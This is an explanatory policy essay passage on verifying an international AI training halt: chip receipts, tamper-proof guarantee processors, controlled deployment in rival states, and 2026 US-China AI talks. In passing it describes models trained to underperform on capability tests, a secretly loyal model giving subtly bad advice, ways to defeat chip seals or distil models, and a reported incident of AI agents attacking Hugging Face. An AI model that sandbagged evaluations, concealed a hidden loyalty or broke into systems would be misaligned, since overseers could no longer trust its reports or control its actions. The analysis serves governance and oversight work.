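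A big data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. If a banned training run took 10²⁷ calculations and each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 100,000 chips would need about nine and a half months and roughly 140 megawatts, which satellites or electricity records would probably reveal. With 10,000 chips spread over a few warehouses, the run would take nearly eight years.

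That is reassuring only if training methods stay the same. If researchers found a method that needed a tenth of the computing power, the 10,000 hidden chips could finish in nine and a half months. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, but a cheat would keep its best methods secret.

**Training runs.** Inspectors also need to know what the declared data centres are doing. Petrie and colleagues describe a system of digital receipts. A small processor next to each chip records how many calculations went into a result, signs the record and passes it on with the result. Adding up the receipts gives the total for the finished model. An outsider can check that the model stayed under the limit without seeing the exact total or anything else about the training.

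The receipts can also help show that a banned run didn't happen. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 3 million chip-days of work. If receipts for permitted work cover 2.95 million of them, the 50,000 unaccounted for are less than 0.2% of what the banned run would need.

A developer could still look for loopholes, such as running one model for months to write training material for another, then declaring that material as ordinary data. Petrie and colleagues think this sort of problem is probably solvable. They are less hopeful about tests of a model's abilities, because a developer could train the model to do badly on them. They call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

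Inspections also reveal information unrelated to compliance. Someone who visits Sarvia's data centres learns how many chips Sarvia could use in a war, how it guards them and where to aim a missile. If the receipts don't settle a question, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a foreign inspector could read the detailed records in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember. This would protect the weights, but not a training method simple enough to remember. An AI inspector that reported only its conclusion would reveal less, but both governments would have to trust it.

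### Chips that enforce the rules

Petrie and colleagues want to build the checking into the hardware to reduce the need to trust foreign inspectors. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in or out. The processor's design would be public, so that any government's engineers could look for hidden switches. If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign receipts. It could also ruin the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

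In the mildest version, the processor only provides evidence. A government could still break the agreement, but the others would probably find out. A stricter version would let several governments control training together. The chips wouldn't start a training run above a certain size without digital signatures from enough of those governments, so neither Sarvia nor Dunmore could train a superintelligence on these chips without foreign consent.

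Deciding how many signatures a project needs revives the old argument about the veto. If five governments take part and all five must sign, Sarvia can block every large project in the world. If three signatures are enough, Dunmore's government and two allies can approve their own projects and refuse Sarvia's. Sarvia would presumably insist on a veto, as the Soviet Union did. If the goal is a halt, a veto is less of a problem than it sounds, because deadlock means that nobody trains anything dangerous.

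The chips might also stop working unless they received an update every few months. Updates would let governments fix flaws and change the rules without negotiating a new treaty. But whoever could withhold the updates could shut down another country's AI industry, so Sarvia would want a say in them too.

A country with its own chip factories could still leave the agreement by making chips without the extra processor. Building up a useful stock would take time, which the others could use to respond. Petrie and colleagues estimate that an agreement would be stable under three conditions: detection must be fast enough to keep a cheat's chance of winning to 75% or less, the participants must see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without an agreement, and they must not value victory at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

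In a rough calculation where keeping the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about the same as keeping the agreement. A president who believes that "whoever wins SI wins" would value victory at far more than 1.5, and would keep the agreement only with a much greater fear of catastrophe or a much smaller chance of getting away with cheating.

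The hardware would take several years to develop. Petrie and colleagues hoped that American export rules and companies' need for security would create demand for early versions. One of those rules would have required strict protection for advanced models in many foreign data centres, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, a month after they published.

### Running the leader's model in a rival state

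The same hardware would allow "controlled deployment", in which a rival runs the developer's model on its own territory with the developer's safeguards in place. Dunmore would encrypt its system so that only certain sealed chips in Sarvia could run it, and only with those safeguards switched on. Sarvians could use the system privately, and Dunmore couldn't take it back, but Sarvians couldn't extract the weights or remove the system's refusals through training.

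This proposal extends a developer's control into a hostile state more literally than any other. The model would refuse to design a nerve agent even when running inside a Sarvian army base, whereas Sarvia's army could soon make a stolen model do whatever it wanted. Sarvia might accept the limits to get a better system than it could build. It would also have less reason to fear domination, and so less reason to attack Dunmore's data centres.

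The arrangement depends on the seals, and Sarvia's engineers could attack them in their own laboratories for years. If each attempt ruins one chip and has an independent 1% chance of extracting the weights, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is more than 99%. A country with 20,000 chips would have lost 2.5% of them and could blame the losses on ordinary breakdowns. Inspectors could demand to see every broken chip, and Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions would need occasional physical inspections. But a single success would let Sarvia steal the superintelligence that Dunmore had delivered, and the theft could not be undone.

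Sarvia could distil the system without breaking a seal, by training its own model on the system's answers using ordinary chips. Anthropic was able to catch Chinese developers distilling Claude because it saw their requests, but Dunmore wouldn't see Sarvia's. Dunmore would have to build detection into the sealed device or make sure Sarvia had few ordinary chips left.

Privacy would also make misuse harder to stop. A filter inside the device could check for attacks split into harmless-looking jobs, as the Chinese spies' attack was in 2025, but nobody at Dunmore could investigate a suspicious pattern. Petrie and colleagues point out that a device asked to find weaknesses in software can't determine whether the user intends to repair or exploit them.

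Sarvia has its own reason to refuse. Its engineers could study the guarantee processor's public design and cut open a sample of chips to check that they matched it, but the model inside would remain secret. That model might be secretly loyal to Dunmore and give the Sarvian army subtly bad advice in a war. Sarvia would have to look for a hidden aim without seeing the weights, like the team that failed in Anthropic's audit experiment. Neutral auditors could examine the weights for both sides if the two governments could agree on whom to appoint.

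Controlled deployment could work sooner for a useful but only moderately dangerous model, where one broken seal would be a setback rather than a disaster. Dunmore would take an enormous risk by starting with a superintelligence.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Real diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's official list of results, which appears in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts these seventh of eight. The White House used nearly the same wording in a fact sheet described in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super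 intelligence", but China's list still uses "AI".

Trump had ruled out anything more. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reported that on the day of Xi's welcome, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Justice Department]!" CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that he afterwards told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead at a year or more. Most measurements suggest a shorter lead, and a president who believes it is that long has less reason to bargain.

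The incident channel could still be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that it might carry a warning when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its companies report such incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

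In July, a warning from Washington would have come too late, because OpenAI itself was slow to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But if the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing could have used the channel to ask about the attack, and Washington could have told OpenAI to check. That might stop a general from mistaking an accident for an act of war.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Nine days earlier, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government seems to have published any results from the dialogue's planned November round. What they said about the leaders' own meeting differs:

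| Subject | American officials | China's published record |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | Trump: agreement on "joint guardrails" and on working towards "reasonable regulations" | Xi: more communication and coordination on safety risks, with AI always under human control |
| Military AI | Bessent: no major military operation without a human involved | No mention in any written statement after the talks |

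Trump's remarks come from Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, and Xi's from the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two versions are compatible, but the American one promises considerably more. Xi has long talked about human control, and Beijing could keep doing so without accepting any particular rule.

Bessent's account of the military agreement isn't consistent either. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but later mentions only "major" operations. A drone that chose on its own to destroy one truck would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

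TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be very hard because, from outside, a strike that an officer considered for an hour looks the same as one approved in two seconds or one that no officer saw. Petrie and colleagues considered putting their sealed chips in drones, but thought it would be very difficult to stop an army from replacing the chips when a war began.

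An earlier promise was narrower but had firmer backing. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced the agreement in writing and an official Chinese summary confirmed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Neither government offered a way to check the promise.

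Other negotiations give little reason to expect quick progress. In September the two countries agreed to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible". The two militaries were still working on it in late November, and differing views within the American administration had slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

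### States that never sign

Even a strict agreement between the United States and China would not bind other governments. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and all three have them. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

North Korea can't make advanced AI chips, so the countries that make them could restrict it even if it didn't sign an agreement. They would have to supply only sealed chips that shut down if moved to an unauthorized location, and stop anyone from renting large amounts of computing power anonymously. China would have to apply the same rules to its own chips. The signatories would also have to stop publishing the weights of their most capable models and protect those weights much better from theft, because running a finished superintelligence takes far fewer chips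 than training one.

These measures would become less effective over time. Petrie and colleagues expect their system to govern only the AI that needs the most computing power, and would rely on intelligence agencies to find smaller hidden stocks of chips. As training methods improve, those stocks could become enough to train a dangerous AI. A halt would give the signatories time to learn how to control a superintelligence or defend against one, but they couldn't count on it to stop every outsider from building one.

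Russia would be harder to deal with outside an agreement, because its nuclear weapons make it dangerous to threaten or sabotage. On the day Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, they also signed a peace declaration with Vladimir Putin. It promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, The Korea Times reported. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February without an agreed successor that included China. Russia had let American inspectors visit its missile bases under that treaty, so it can accept intrusive checks when it gets the same access in return. It might join an AI agreement on similar terms, particularly if staying out meant getting no chips from China.

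The signatories would also need a plan for an outsider that came close to superintelligence. They might agree in advance to restart their work together, under joint control, so that no signatory used the emergency to get ahead. But such a clause would give any signatory that wanted to end the halt a reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress.
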